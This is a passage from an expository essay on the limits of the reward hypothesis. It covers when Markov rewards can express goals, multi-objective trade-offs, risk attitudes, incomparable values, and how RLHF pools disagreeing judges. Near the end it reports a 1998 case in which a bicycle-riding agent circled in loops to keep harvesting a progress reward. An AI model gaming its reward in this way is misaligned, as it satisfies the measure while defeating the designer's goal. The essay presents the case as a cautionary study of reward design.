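$$V(R,R) + V(B,B) = d_1 r_1(R) + d_2 r_2(R) + d_1 r_1(B) + d_2 r_2(B)$$

The two bad policies have the same four terms, so

$$V(R,R) + V(B,B) = V(R,B) + V(B,R)$$

If both good policies were better than both bad ones, the left side would be larger than the right. The sides are equal, so no Markov reward can express the owner's goal.

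For example, suppose red contributes 5 points in the first room and 2 in the second, while blue contributes 3 and 4. The good policies, red–red and blue–blue, are then worth 7 each, while the bad ones, red–blue and blue–red, are worth 9 and 5. Whatever rewards the owner chooses, the average of the good policies will equal the average of the bad ones.

Abel and colleagues use the opposite case, in which the agent must act differently in the two states. They add that no choice of discount or movement rules would make the task expressible, because whenever a policy falls short of the best, changing its action in some single state gives a policy at least as good. In this task, changing the action in either state turns a good policy into a bad one. So if one good policy is worse than the other, some bad policy is at least as good as the worse one. If the good policies tie for best, a bad policy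 that combines their actions ties with them.

A small change to the goal makes it expressible. Suppose the owner will accept anything except blue in both rooms. With one visit to each room, no discount and 1 point for each red light, red–red earns 2, the mixed policies earn 1 each, and blue–blue earns 0. But no reward can make the three acceptable policies equal to each other and better than blue–blue. If red–red ties with red–blue, the colours are worth the same in the second room. The same is true in the first room if red–red ties with blue–red, so blue–blue would tie too.

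### Finding a reward or showing that none exists

If Alice knows how the environment works, she can test whether a reward can express her task. She first calculates how often each policy visits each state and takes each action there. A policy's value is the sum of the unknown rewards weighted by these frequencies, so "this policy is better than that one" is a linear inequality. The algorithm of Abel and colleagues combines these inequalities into a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. It searches for rewards that separate the policies by a positive gap, and if it finds none, it reports that no such reward exists.

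Even a small environment with four states and three actions has 3⁴ = 81 policies. For a set of acceptable policies, though, the algorithm only has to compare each one with the rejected policies that differ from it in a single state, and each has at most eight such neighbours. This is enough because a series of single-state improvements leads from any policy to the best one. If the series starts at a rejected policy and ends at an acceptable one, it must pass through one of those neighbours.

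If Alice can use any numbers as rewards, the algorithm takes polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. If she may use only a finite list, such as 0 and 1, deciding whether a reward can express an ordering of policies is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known.

Alice can also look for one reward that works in several environments by combining their inequalities. She may fail even if each environment has a reward that expresses her task. In the paper's example, the agent should take action 1 in one state and action 2 in another. Action 1 means "stay" and action 2 means "switch" in the first environment, and the meanings are reversed in the second. A reward that depends only on the state would have to favour different states in the two environments. But this example is weak evidence about rewards in general, because Alice could solve the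 problem by rewarding the correct actions directly.

To see how common inexpressible tasks are, Abel and colleagues ran the algorithm on 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tested. The environments usually had four states, three actions and a discount factor of 0.95. In nearly all settings, a reward could express some but not all of the sets. The fraction it could express fell as the acceptable policies became more different from each other, which fits the two-room proof, where the two good policies have no action in common. The experiment shows that inexpressible tasks are common among possible tasks, but random sets are a poor guide to what people want, so it doesn't show that they are common among tasks anyone would set.

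In a second experiment, an agent had to cross a 4 × 3 grid with a goal in one square and a fire in another, and slipped sideways on 35% of its moves. Alice accepted two extremely cautious policies. Under both, an agent next to the fire chose a direction that could never lead into it and relied on a slip to make progress. The researchers trained the agent with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, for 250 episodes of ten steps and repeated this 50 times. With the reward designed by Alice's algorithm, the agent quickly learned an acceptable policy. The usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire led to slightly different behaviour, because it expresses a slightly different task.

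### Several objectives, and things the agent could have done

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study kinds of goals that engineers already use. They require a reward to rank all policies correctly, including poor ones. Requiring only that one chosen deterministic policy be optimal would be much easier to satisfy, because a designer can always give 0 points for that policy's actions and −1 for all others.

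One class is tasks with several objectives. A relief agency might judge its plans by how well the worse-off of two villages does. If the villages have received equal help, the next truck can go to either, but if one has received more, the truck should go to the other. The right action depends on past deliveries, so a Markov reward that ignores them can't express the goal. Skalse and Abate prove that a Markov reward can express a goal with several objectives only if the goal amounts to a weighted sum of them.

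Keeping objectives separate can also solve problems that seem to have only one objective. Miura's *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that several rewards together can always pick out a given set of deterministic policies. Suppose the robot visits the two rooms equally often. One score could give +1 for red in the first room and −1 for red in the second, and another score could do the reverse. If the owner requires both totals to be at least 0, red–red and blue–blue pass and the mixed policies fail. This method doesn't extend to random policies. A robot that tosses a coin for each light also averages 0 on both scores, although its lights fail to match half the time.

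Another class, which Skalse and Abate call modal tasks, concerns what the agent could do, whether or not it does it. Their example is "you should always be able to return to the start state". A robot that drops down a shaft while exploring a cave breaks this rule if there is no way back up, even if it never tries to leave. For any particular cave, a designer can write an ordinary reward by listing every place the robot couldn't return from. But no single reward works for every cave, and a designer who could make the list would already know what the robot was supposed to learn by exploring.

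Such goals have practical uses. An agent trained in a simulation may face greater dangers in the real world, so telling it to avoid places from which it could quickly get into trouble might work better than telling it only to avoid trouble. Skalse and Abate sketch, but do not test, a method in which the agent learns a second value function for getting back to the start. Its ordinary reward is multiplied by a number that falls to zero where return is impossible.

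*The Reward Hypothesis is False*, an earlier workshop version of the paper, presented these classes, along with risk aversion, as a disproof. That was an overstatement, because Sutton's hypothesis requires a single number at each step but doesn't require that number to depend only on the latest state and action, or the discount to stay the same.

### Two kinds of caution

Caution about risk can mean two things, and only one of them conflicts with the utility axioms. Skalse and Abate imagine someone who prefers a certain 5 points to a 50% chance of 11, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists usually explain this preference with a concave utility, in which each additional point matters less than the one before. If the utility of a total is its square root, the certain 5 points have a utility of about 2.24, while the gamble has an expected utility of about 1.66.

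This person is still maximising an expected utility, and so satisfies all four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern. But the right choice depends on past winnings, so an agent that sees only the current offer can't always choose correctly. Suppose the same person can now take 9 points for certain or a 50% chance of 25. If they have no points yet, the certain points have a utility of 3 and the gamble has an expected utility of 2.5, so the certain points are better. If they already have 100 points, taking the certain points brings their utility to √109 ≈ 10.44, while the gamble averages (√100 + √125)/2 ≈ 10.59, so the gamble is better.

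Replacing each reward by its square root doesn't give the square root of the return, since √9 + √16 is 7 and √25 is 5. Skalse and Abate prove that, for any fixed discount of 0.5 or more, whenever two Markov rewards rank all possible trajectories the same way, one return is the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. A Markov reward therefore can't turn a return into its square root, its logarithm or any other standard risk-averse utility.

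The fixed discount matters here. Consider the utility $1 - 2^{-G}$, where $G$ is an undiscounted total of rewards that are never negative. For a step that earns $r$ points,

$$1 - 2^{-(r+G)} = (1 - 2^{-r}) + 2^{-r}(1 - 2^{-G})$$

This has the form of a reward plus a discount times the utility of what follows. A step that earns 1 point gets a reward of 0.5 and a discount of 0.5, so two such steps have the correct utility of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. A Markov reward can therefore express this kind of caution if the discount can vary from step to step. The reward doesn't need to depend on past winnings, because someone with this utility accepts the same gambles however much they have already won.

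The French economist Maurice Allais described the other kind of caution in 1953. Suppose a lottery has 100 tickets, and you will draw one at random. You first choose between prizes A and B, and then, in a separate lottery, between C and D:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
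| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people choose A, because it makes them rich for certain, but then choose D, because C and D will probably both pay nothing and D has the bigger prize. These choices violate the independence axiom. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D, so they shouldn't affect either choice. On the other eleven tickets, A is identical to C and B to D, so anyone who chooses A should also choose C.

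No utility function fits both choices. If nothing has a utility of 0, preferring A to B means that

$$u(1) > 0.89\,u(1) + 0.10\,u(5), \quad \text{so} \quad 0.11\,u(1) > 0.10\,u(5)$$

where the amounts are in millions. Preferring D to C means that 0.10 u(5) > 0.11 u(1), which is the opposite. Memory can't resolve this contradiction, because each lottery is a single decision with no relevant past.

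In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues write that the independence axiom rules out "risk-sensitive objectives" because of the Allais paradox. The axiom does rule out Allais's choices, but not the square-root utility, which is risk-sensitive and still satisfies independence.

A defender of expected utility could say that people who choose A and D are making a mistake, or that they care about regret and feel worse about winning nothing after turning down a certain million. On the second view, "nothing" under B and "nothing" under D are different outcomes with different utilities, so the contradiction disappears. This defence works only if the description of an outcome includes the options the person turned down.

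Engineers sometimes deliberately choose goals that violate independence. One such goal is to maximize conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, which is a policy's average return in the worst cases, such as the worst half. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) gives gambles that show the violation. By the worst-half standard, 0 points for certain is better than an even chance of −1 or 2, which scores −1. The preference reverses if a coin toss decides whether the agent gets 2 points outright or gets the option it chose. With the certain option, the worst half of cases still averages 0. With the gamble, the agent gets −1 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise, so the worst half averages 0.5.

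### Can a larger state save the reward?

The two-room problem is easy to solve if the state can be redefined to include the colour of the last light. The robot then gets a point whenever the next room's light matches. Bowling and colleagues point out that the 2021 results concern rewards defined on a state space that was fixed in advance. Abel and colleagues had anticipated this objection and replied that rewards which depend on the whole history may be an unreasonable target for learning, because there are so many possible histories.

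For many goals, a summary of the history is enough. Ávila Pires and colleagues study a summary called stock, a running total of past rewards that can start at any number the designer likes. If $c_t$ is the stock at step $t$,

$$c_{t+1} = \frac{c_t + r_{t+1}}{\gamma}$$

Dividing by the discount factor converts past earnings into future points, which count for less. If γ is 0.9, an agent that starts with no stock and earns 9 points has a stock of 10, because it would take 10 points at the next step to add as much to the return.

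Suppose an agent should collect exactly three apples, and future rewards are not discounted. Its stock starts at −3 and rises by 1 with each apple, and the utility of the final stock is minus its distance from 0. If the designer rewards each change in utility, the first three apples earn 1 point each and a fourth loses 1 point. This reward depends only on the current stock and the next one, so it is Markov once the state includes the stock. The same agent will collect two apples if its stock starts at −2. In the video game Pong, researchers could make a single trained agent reach various specific scores by setting its stock.

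Tracking the stock of points also solves the problem of the square-root utility. If the reward is the increase in the square root of the total, gaining 9 points is worth 3 to an agent with none and about 0.44 to an agent with 100, so an agent that maximises these rewards makes the right choice in each case. Silver and his co-authors wrote in *Reward is enough* that a scalar reward can represent risk-averse utilities. For most utilities of the total return, this is true only if the state includes the total.

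Ávila Pires and colleagues also prove when the method works. If the task has a maximum length and no discount, and the rewards have finite averages, the method works for any expected utility of the total. With a discount, multiplying every total by the discount factor γ must also leave the ranking of gambles unchanged. A prize for finishing with more than 10 points fails this test when γ = 0.9, since 11 points would win it but 0.9 × 11 = 9.9 would not. The designer can get around this by starting the stock at −10 and giving the prize for anything above 0. For discounted tasks that may never end, the proof also needs a limit on how steep the utility curve can be, so it doesn't cover the square root, which gets steeper without limit near zero.

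If a goal isn't an expected utility, no reward based on the state and stock can reproduce its ranking of policies, but a designer may still find the best policy. For CVaR, the designer sets a target return, finds the policy with the smallest average shortfall below it, and repeats this for other targets. To score each target, the designer divides that shortfall by the fraction of worst outcomes that CVaR averages, then subtracts the result from the target. The policy found for the highest-scoring target is the best one. Each step is an ordinary expected-utility problem, but the reward changes with the target, so the search needs more than one reward.

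An agent can optimise some goals that are not expected utilities if it learns the whole distribution of its returns instead of only the average. One such goal is to treat every chance of a negative total return, large or small, as equally unacceptable. Ávila Pires and colleagues show that their method can optimise this goal in undiscounted tasks of limited length.

Stock adds only one number to the agent's memory, but it can greatly increase how much the agent must learn. If a robot has 100 possible positions and its stock can be any whole number from 0 to 1,000, it has to learn what to do in 100,100 situations instead of 100. Neural networks can reduce the amount of learning by treating similar stock values alike. With other kinds of records, the number of situations grows faster. A robot that must remember which of 20 rooms it has cleaned needs to distinguish 2²⁰ combinations, about a million,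 for every position.

Even a reward based on a complete record of past events may not capture modal goals, which concern what an agent could do. Two robots could take the same path through different caves and see exactly the same things, while only one of them could still get out. A reward function could give them different rewards only if the state included a map of the places they had not visited.

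## What is lost when several values or several people are weighed in one number?

A larger state helps a designer only if the goal already ranks the options, and sometimes it doesn't. A person who cares about two things may be unable to say which of two plans is better, and each member of a group may rank the plans differently, but a single reward still puts the plans in one order.

### Values without a common unit

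In *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, Chang (2013) calls values incommensurable if no common unit measures them, and options incomparable if there is no true ranking of them in the respect that matters, such as beauty or well-being. Options can involve incommensurable values and still be easy to compare. For example, a lifetime achievement does more for a person's well-being than a slice of apple pie, though no unit measures how much more (Chang 2017, *Hard Choices*).

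Incommensurability threatens the reward hypothesis less than it may seem to, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem constructs its unit of value from choices between gambles instead of starting with one. Incomparability is a bigger problem because it conflicts with the completeness axiom.

Chang's case against completeness begins with an example about dessert. Suppose you taste a lemon sorbet and an apple pie, and neither tastes better to you. Adding whipped cream makes the pie tastier, but it still doesn't taste better to you than the sorbet. If the sorbet and the plain pie had been equally tasty, anything tastier than the plain pie would also have been tastier than the sorbet. So the sorbet and the plain pie weren't equally tasty, even though neither tasted better.

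This is the small-improvement argument, and no utility function can describe these preferences. If neither dessert has the higher utility, both must have the same utility, say 7. The cream raises the pie to 7.5, above the sorbet's 7, so the function wrongly implies that you prefer the pie with cream to the sorbet. Chang cites experimental work suggesting that people do make such judgments.

Some philosophers think one dessert is better, or the two are equal, and you just don't know which. Chang replies that you are the authority on what tastes better to you right now. Others think "better" is vague in such cases. Chang's own view is that the desserts are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. A thimbleful of sorbet is clearly worse than a generous slice of pie, so the two desserts are comparable, but an ordinary bowl and an ordinary slice differ in quality without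 either being better. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, concludes that standard utility functions may be unable to model all rational preferences. If the problem is only ignorance, a complete ranking exists, but a designer would still have to discover it.

The mathematician Robert Aumann had objected to completeness decades earlier in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann, 1962). He called it "perhaps the most questionable" of the utility axioms and found it hard to accept even as a standard of rationality. It covers some choices a person will never face and others too complex to judge honestly. Someone might prefer cocoa to a gamble with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea, and prefer the gamble if the percentages were reversed, but be unwilling to name an exact break-even point.

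Aumann found that much of utility theory survives without the completeness axiom. There is still a utility function that assigns the higher number to whichever gamble a person prefers, but a higher number no longer implies a preference. An agent that maximised this function would respect every preference the person has, but it would also act on many that the person doesn't have.

A set of utility functions can avoid these invented preferences. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, show that, under the other standard axioms, one gamble is at least as good as another exactly when every function in some set gives it at least as high a number. Two functions are enough for the desserts:

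| | Sorbet | Plain pie | Pie with cream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function 1 | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Function 2 | 5 | 8 | 9 |

Both functions favour adding cream to the pie, but they disagree about whether either pie is better than the sorbet.

Defenders of completeness can point to what Chang calls a value pump. If you have no preference between the pie with cream and the sorbet, you might swap the pie for the sorbet, then the sorbet for a plain pie, and lose the cream for nothing. But you can avoid this without a complete ranking if you remember what you have given up and refuse anything worse.

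### Compromises that no weights can find

*Reward is enough* (Silver and colleagues) states that one reward can represent "weighted combinations of objectives". A weighted sum is the simplest kind of scalarisation, which turns scores on several objectives into one number. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) replied that weighted sums limit the solutions an agent can find.

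Suppose someone wants both rest and adventure from a holiday and scores three options:

| Holiday | Rest | Adventure |
|---|---|---|
| Beach | 10 | 0 |
| Climbing | 0 | 10 |
| Walking tour | 4 | 4 |

If rest has weight $w$ and adventure has weight $1-w$, the totals are $10w$ for the beach, $10(1-w)$ for climbing, and 4 for the walking tour. Either the beach or climbing always totals at least 5, so the walking tour never has the highest total. But a person who wants the worse of the two scores to be as high as possible should choose the walking tour, because its worse score is 4 and the others' is 0.

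The walking tour is also a reasonable choice because no other holiday scores at least as high on both counts and higher on one. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) calls the set of such options the Pareto front. Weighted sums do not select the walking tour because it falls below the straight line between the beach and climbing. If it had scored 6 and 6, equal weights would have selected it.

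Tossing a coin between the beach and climbing gives an average of 5 for rest and 5 for adventure, which beats the walking tour on both. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) proves that when an agent may act at random, weighted sums can find every Pareto-optimal policy. But a weighted sum that finds a policy may not rank it above the others. With a weight of one half on each value, the beach, climbing and the coin toss all total 5, so the agent has no reason to toss the coin instead of always choosing the beach.

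The average also matters less to someone who will take only one holiday, because whichever way the coin lands, they get none of one thing they wanted. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) explains that researchers therefore distinguish between two ways of scoring a gamble. The first is to average the outcomes and then take the worse score, which gives the coin toss 5, so it beats the walking tour. The second is to take the worse score of each outcome and then average, which gives the coin toss 0, so it loses. Someone who travels every year might reasonably use the first method, since they could alternate between the beach and climbing.

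*A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a similar conflict in a simulated task called Space Traders. An agent that follows one fixed policy with probability 0.65 and another with probability 0.35 does better on average than a third fixed policy. But its results vary widely, and a more consistent outcome may be preferable for many problems.

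A single reward can express the wish that the lower of two scores be high in every outcome, as long as the state includes both running totals. The designer rewards each increase in the lower total. If a traveller has 4 points for rest and 3 for adventure, another point for adventure earns a reward of 1, but the next earns nothing because the lower total is still 4. The holiday example therefore counts against weighted sums but not against every single-number reward.

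A preference for making the lower of two averages as high as possible is harder to express in one number, because it violates the independence axiom. Judged by the lower average, the beach and climbing are equally bad, but a coin toss between them is better than either. Bowling and colleagues note that independence is closely connected to reinforcement learning with several objectives. Ordinary ideas of fairness show the same pattern. A parent with one concert ticket and two children may prefer tossing a coin to handing the ticket to either child. No expected utility can represent this preference unless the description of each outcome includes how the parent made the decision.

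Vamplew and colleagues also argue that separate rewards make it easier for an agent to adapt when priorities change. Suppose a delivery agent gets one point for each unit of speed and one for each unit of safety. If it receives only the total, a 7 could mean 7 for speed and none for safety, or 3 for speed and 4 for safety. If its owner then decides that safety should count double, the total gives the agent little basis for recalculating the value of its policies. An agent that learned a value function for each objective can immediately do this for the policies it knows.

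Silver and his co-authors described methods for handling several objectives as solutions to special cases. Vamplew and colleagues argue the reverse, that a single reward is a list of rewards with only one entry, so the list is the more general case. They are right about the mathematics, but a list of rewards doesn't determine what an agent should do until someone adds a rule for choosing.

Weights can also be a poor way to control the agent. In the holiday example, raising the weight on rest from 0.49 to 0.51 makes the agent switch from always climbing to always going to the beach. One alternative is to minimise the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal score of 10 on both values. If the agent may choose at random and rest has a weight of 0.7, it then goes to the beach 70% of the time, for average scores of 7 on rest and 3 on the other value. For a smoothed version of this rule, *A Single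 Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* proves that, under certain conditions, each set of weights has exactly one best combination of average scores, and a small change in the weights changes those scores only a little.

Vamplew and colleagues also raise a safety concern, imagining a parrot that gets loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. A system that tracks these objectives separately could detect that the trade-off is unfamiliar, then ask a person or shut down. This would help only if the designers had included animal safety among the objectives. If they forgot it, it would be missing from the list just as it would be from a weighted sum.

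### Choosing without an exchange rate

A defender of single rewards can answer that every agent has to choose. A car that turns left instead of right has treated left as at least as good. If trade-offs are unavoidable, it seems better to write down the relative weights than to leave them implicit.

A person can choose between two values without first fixing an exchange rate between them. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) discusses a student of the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre who had to decide between joining the Free French forces and caring for his mother. The options were not equally good, because a slightly larger contribution to the war would not have settled the matter. According to Wang, people can often resolve such choices by deliberating until they form a preference, even if they learn no new facts. The exchange rate implied by the student's decision would then result from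 his deliberation, so he couldn't have used it to decide.

A rate of exchange between values that is implied by one decision may also be wrong for the next. Chang describes an emergency-room doctor who could save lives for 20 hours a day but works 16 and spends some of the remaining time on good meals. The doctor isn't mistaken about the value of life, and wouldn't leave a dying patient to have dinner. A designer could write a reward that depends on the situation, but would have to anticipate the situations and decide what matters in each.

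Two of Wang's examples show that it matters a lot when people make the trade-off. The planning software in a self-driving car typically gives each possible path a single score, a weighted sum of safety, comfort, progress and other objectives. Engineers set the weights by running test scenarios, and nobody claims that the weights are a defensible ethical judgment about who should bear which risks.

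In the other example, researchers led by Dimitris Bertsimas used a simulation based on US registry data to compare hundreds of rules for allocating donated livers. Sharing organs over longer distances helps the sickest patients wherever they live, but it also increases transport time. Each rule combines its criteria into a single ranking of patients, for example by subtracting a penalty for distance from a score for medical urgency. But the researchers reported deaths, regional inequality and transport distance separately for each rule. They identified rules that were worse than some alternative, and left the choice among the rest to policymakers. Hospitals still get one ranking, and policymakers can see what they would give up under each rule.

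A Pareto front can't settle this kind of choice by itself. Wang points out that preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake would both be Pareto-optimal if cake were one of the objectives, even though the choice between them is easy. A Pareto front also can't distinguish equally good options from incomparable ones, because in both cases each option is better than the other in some respect.

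Wang concludes that AI agents designed as optimisers can't recognise a hard choice, but thinks this problem may be solvable. One way could be to use a set of utility functions. If every function gives two options the same number, they are equally good, and the agent can pick either. If the functions rank the options differently, the agent can report a hard choice and ask someone. This leaves what Wang calls the resolution problem. To settle a hard choice as a person does, instead of picking arbitrarily, an agent would have to change its own objectives, and its designers may not want to let it.

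### From many judges to one score

When a decision affects several people, weighing them in one number means deciding how much one person's gain offsets another's loss. The philosopher John Rawls objected to such trade-offs because he thought a benefit to one person doesn't compensate another for a hardship. Developers of language models routinely make them when they combine many people's judgments into one reward.

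Developers usually do this through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Developers pool these judgments and use them to train a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score. They then train the language model to produce answers with high scores.

The usual link between scores and judgments is the Bradley–Terry formula. If $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the scores of two answers, the probability that a judge prefers A is

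$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 point gives 73%, and a lead of 2 points gives 88%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded judgments most probable. If 75 of 100 judges prefer A, the best-fitting lead is ln(75/25), or about 1.10.

*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) observes that most RLHF methods assume a single underlying reward and treat disagreement as noise. Suppose 60 of 100 judges prefer a blunt answer to a gentle one. All of them might be nearly indifferent, each picking the blunt answer six times out of ten, or 60 might always want bluntness and 40 always want gentleness. In both cases the fitted score for the blunt answer is 0.41 higher, and a language model that maximises the score will always be blunt.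 This hardly matters in the first case, but in the second, 40 people never get the answer they want.

With three or more answers, majority preferences can form a cycle even when each judge's preferences are transitive. Suppose judge 1 ranks the answers A, B, C, judge 2 ranks them B, C, A, and judge 3 ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three judges prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

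In a Bradley–Terry fit, the slope of the log-probability of the data with respect to an answer's score is the number of comparisons the answer won minus the number the formula predicts it would win. The slope is zero at the best fit, so the two numbers are equal. In the cycle, each answer wins three of its six comparisons. Equal scores predict three wins each, so the reward model gives every answer the same score.

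The reward model therefore predicts an even split on every pair, although the judges split 2 to 1 each time and none was indifferent. A tie is still a fair verdict, because the three answers are in the same position. But the scores lose the distinction between a divided group and an indifferent one.

When there is no cycle, an answer with a higher score still has a better predicted chance against every rival, so if judges compare all pairs equally often, the scores rank answers by their total number of wins. This is the Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter gives an option one point for every option ranked below it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) therefore describes the loss function of a reward model as a "hidden ballot box", and lists insensitivity to majorities among the problems it can cause.

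Five judges are enough to show this problem. Three rank the answers A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A:

| | Points from the three judges | Points from the two judges | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 2 |

A majority prefers A to each of the other answers, but B gets the highest score. The fitted model predicts that about 58% of judges would prefer B to A, but only 40% do. Without C in the comparisons, A would have scored higher than B, so the ranking of two answers can depend on a third that nobody ranks first.

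The three judges could also get their way by lying. If they claimed to prefer C to B, the totals would be 6 for A, 4 for B and 5 for C, and A would win.

B may not be the wrong result, since two judges rank A last and none ranks B last. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no voting rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a complete and transitive group ranking while meeting three modest conditions. The rule must follow unanimous preferences, rank any two options using only people's rankings of those two, and not let one person dictate the result. The Borda count breaks the second condition, as the effect of removing C shows. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey, therefore treats fitting a reward model to people who disagree as both preference aggregation and statistical estimation.

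### Alternatives to pooling everyone's judgments

Somebody has to choose the people whose judgments the aggregation rule combines. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that a reward model trained on the judgments of an unrepresentative group of contractors doesn't represent society's preferences. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites 2026 work by Ali and colleagues, which found that the demographic mix of the judges, the rating scale and the treatment of disagreement can all change how the trained model behaves.

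One alternative is to learn a separate reward for each group and maximise the reward of whichever group does worst, as MaxMin-RLHF does. Suppose a majority of 60% gives a blunt answer 10 points and a gentle answer 4, while the remaining 40% give them 0 and 8. The weighted average is 6 for the blunt answer and 5.6 for the gentle one, so a model that maximises the average gives the blunt answer. The lowest group score is 0 for the blunt answer and 4 for the gentle one, so a model trained to maximise that score gives the gentle answer.

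But pairwise judgments determine only the differences between scores, so the zero point for each group is arbitrary. If we add 5 to both of the minority's scores, its preferences stay the same, but the worst-off group now gets 5 from the blunt answer and 4 from the gentle one, so the max-min rule switches to the blunt answer. To use the rule, someone has to decide how one group's scores compare with another's, because the judgments alone don't determine that.

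Other methods avoid the problem by using only how often people prefer one answer to another. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy that no other policy would beat in head-to-head comparisons. A related voting rule, the maximal lottery, chooses among options at random, with probabilities set so that no alternative would beat the lottery on average. In the three-judge cycle, the lottery gives each answer a one-third chance, and with the five judges it always chooses A. But it would also give everyone the blunt answer in the 60–40 example, because a majority prefers it. According to the economics survey, some of the work connecting these methods to social choice is still in preprint.

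Personalisation prevents the majority's preference from overriding everyone else's by giving blunt answers to people who want them and gentle answers to others. This usually requires knowing who made which judgment, or inferring hidden groups from the data. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* addresses the case where judgments are anonymous but the system must still adapt to new users. Personalisation works well for tone, but it can't settle disagreements about outcomes that people have to share. For example, residents may disagree about how fast delivery robots should travel on their street, but a robot can't travel at a different speed for each of them.

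Even a good aggregation of preferences can be lost in the final stage of training. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* points out that a reward model may satisfy desirable voting principles while the policy trained on it does not. For example, a reward model might score two condolence letters almost equally, but a language model that maximises the score will write the higher-scoring one every time. *Hidden Consensus* raises a related problem with the judgments. When judges must pick one of two answers, the record doesn't show whether they would have accepted both. If nine out of ten judges pick the formal letter but all ten find the informal one acceptable, the reward model learns only that formality wins 90% of the time.

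## If any behaviour fits some reward, what does the reward hypothesis say?

Although Markov rewards can't express every goal, almost any behaviour is optimal for some Markov reward. For any policy that always chooses the same action in the same state, we can define a reward that gives the agent +1 when it takes the action the policy prescribes and −1 when it takes any other. Following the policy then earns the maximum reward at every step, so the policy is optimal even if it is pointless, such as one that makes a robot drive into a wall all day.

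A reward of 0 for everything fits even more. Every policy earns 0, so every policy is optimal, including one that acts at random. (A random policy can never be the only optimal one. If tossing a coin between left and right is optimal, always going left must be just as good.)

Critics can therefore object that the reward hypothesis is empty. If every possible behaviour maximises some reward, knowing that an agent maximises reward doesn't help us predict what it will do.

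### Why behaviour doesn't reveal a reward

The same freedom causes problems in inverse reinforcement learning, where an observer looks for a reward that explains an agent's observed actions. A commuter who cycles to the station every morning might want to reach the station, get some exercise or pass a particular bakery. A reward for any of these would explain the behaviour, and so would a reward of 0.

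Watching the commuter in other situations helps. If the commuter takes a taxi on the day the bicycle breaks, exercise can't be the whole explanation. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) explains in general terms why combining evidence from several tasks reduces the ambiguity.

Some ambiguity remains even if the observer sees many choices. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) uses language models' decisions to infer what they are trying to avoid. It points out that the standard model of noisy choice does not determine the scale of the losses. Someone who picks tea over coffee 73% of the time may have a weak preference and choose carefully, or have a strong preference and choose carelessly.

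### The runner who must mind getting slower

In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell found a family of changes to a reward that leave the best policy the same. They were studying shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to encourage an agent before it reaches a distant goal. Careless shaping changes the goal, as happened in 1998 when Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm taught an agent to ride a bicycle and rewarded it for making progress towards a destination. The agent learned to ride in a loop and collect the progress reward repeatedly.

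The remedy is to charge the agent for losing ground. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds the following reward to a move from $s$ to $s'$:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over an endless path through the states $s_0, s_1, s_2, \ldots$, the discounted extra rewards add up to

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \cdots = -\Phi(s_0)$$

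Every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the discount is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, only the first term remains. The agent can't change where it started, so shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged.

Abel and Ho give the example of a runner who wants to finish the Boston marathon in under four hours and, for motivation, tries to beat the previous day's time. A runner who enjoys each improvement and doesn't mind getting slower would do best by alternating between getting slower and getting faster. Suppose instead that being slow has a potential of 0, being fast has a potential of 10, and the discount is 0.9. Getting faster earns 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 points, and getting slower again loses 10. The loss comes a step later, so it is discounted to 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the two changes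 together earn nothing.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that this form is necessary. Any other added reward may make a worse policy optimal in some environment, so a designer who uses one needs to know more about the environment.

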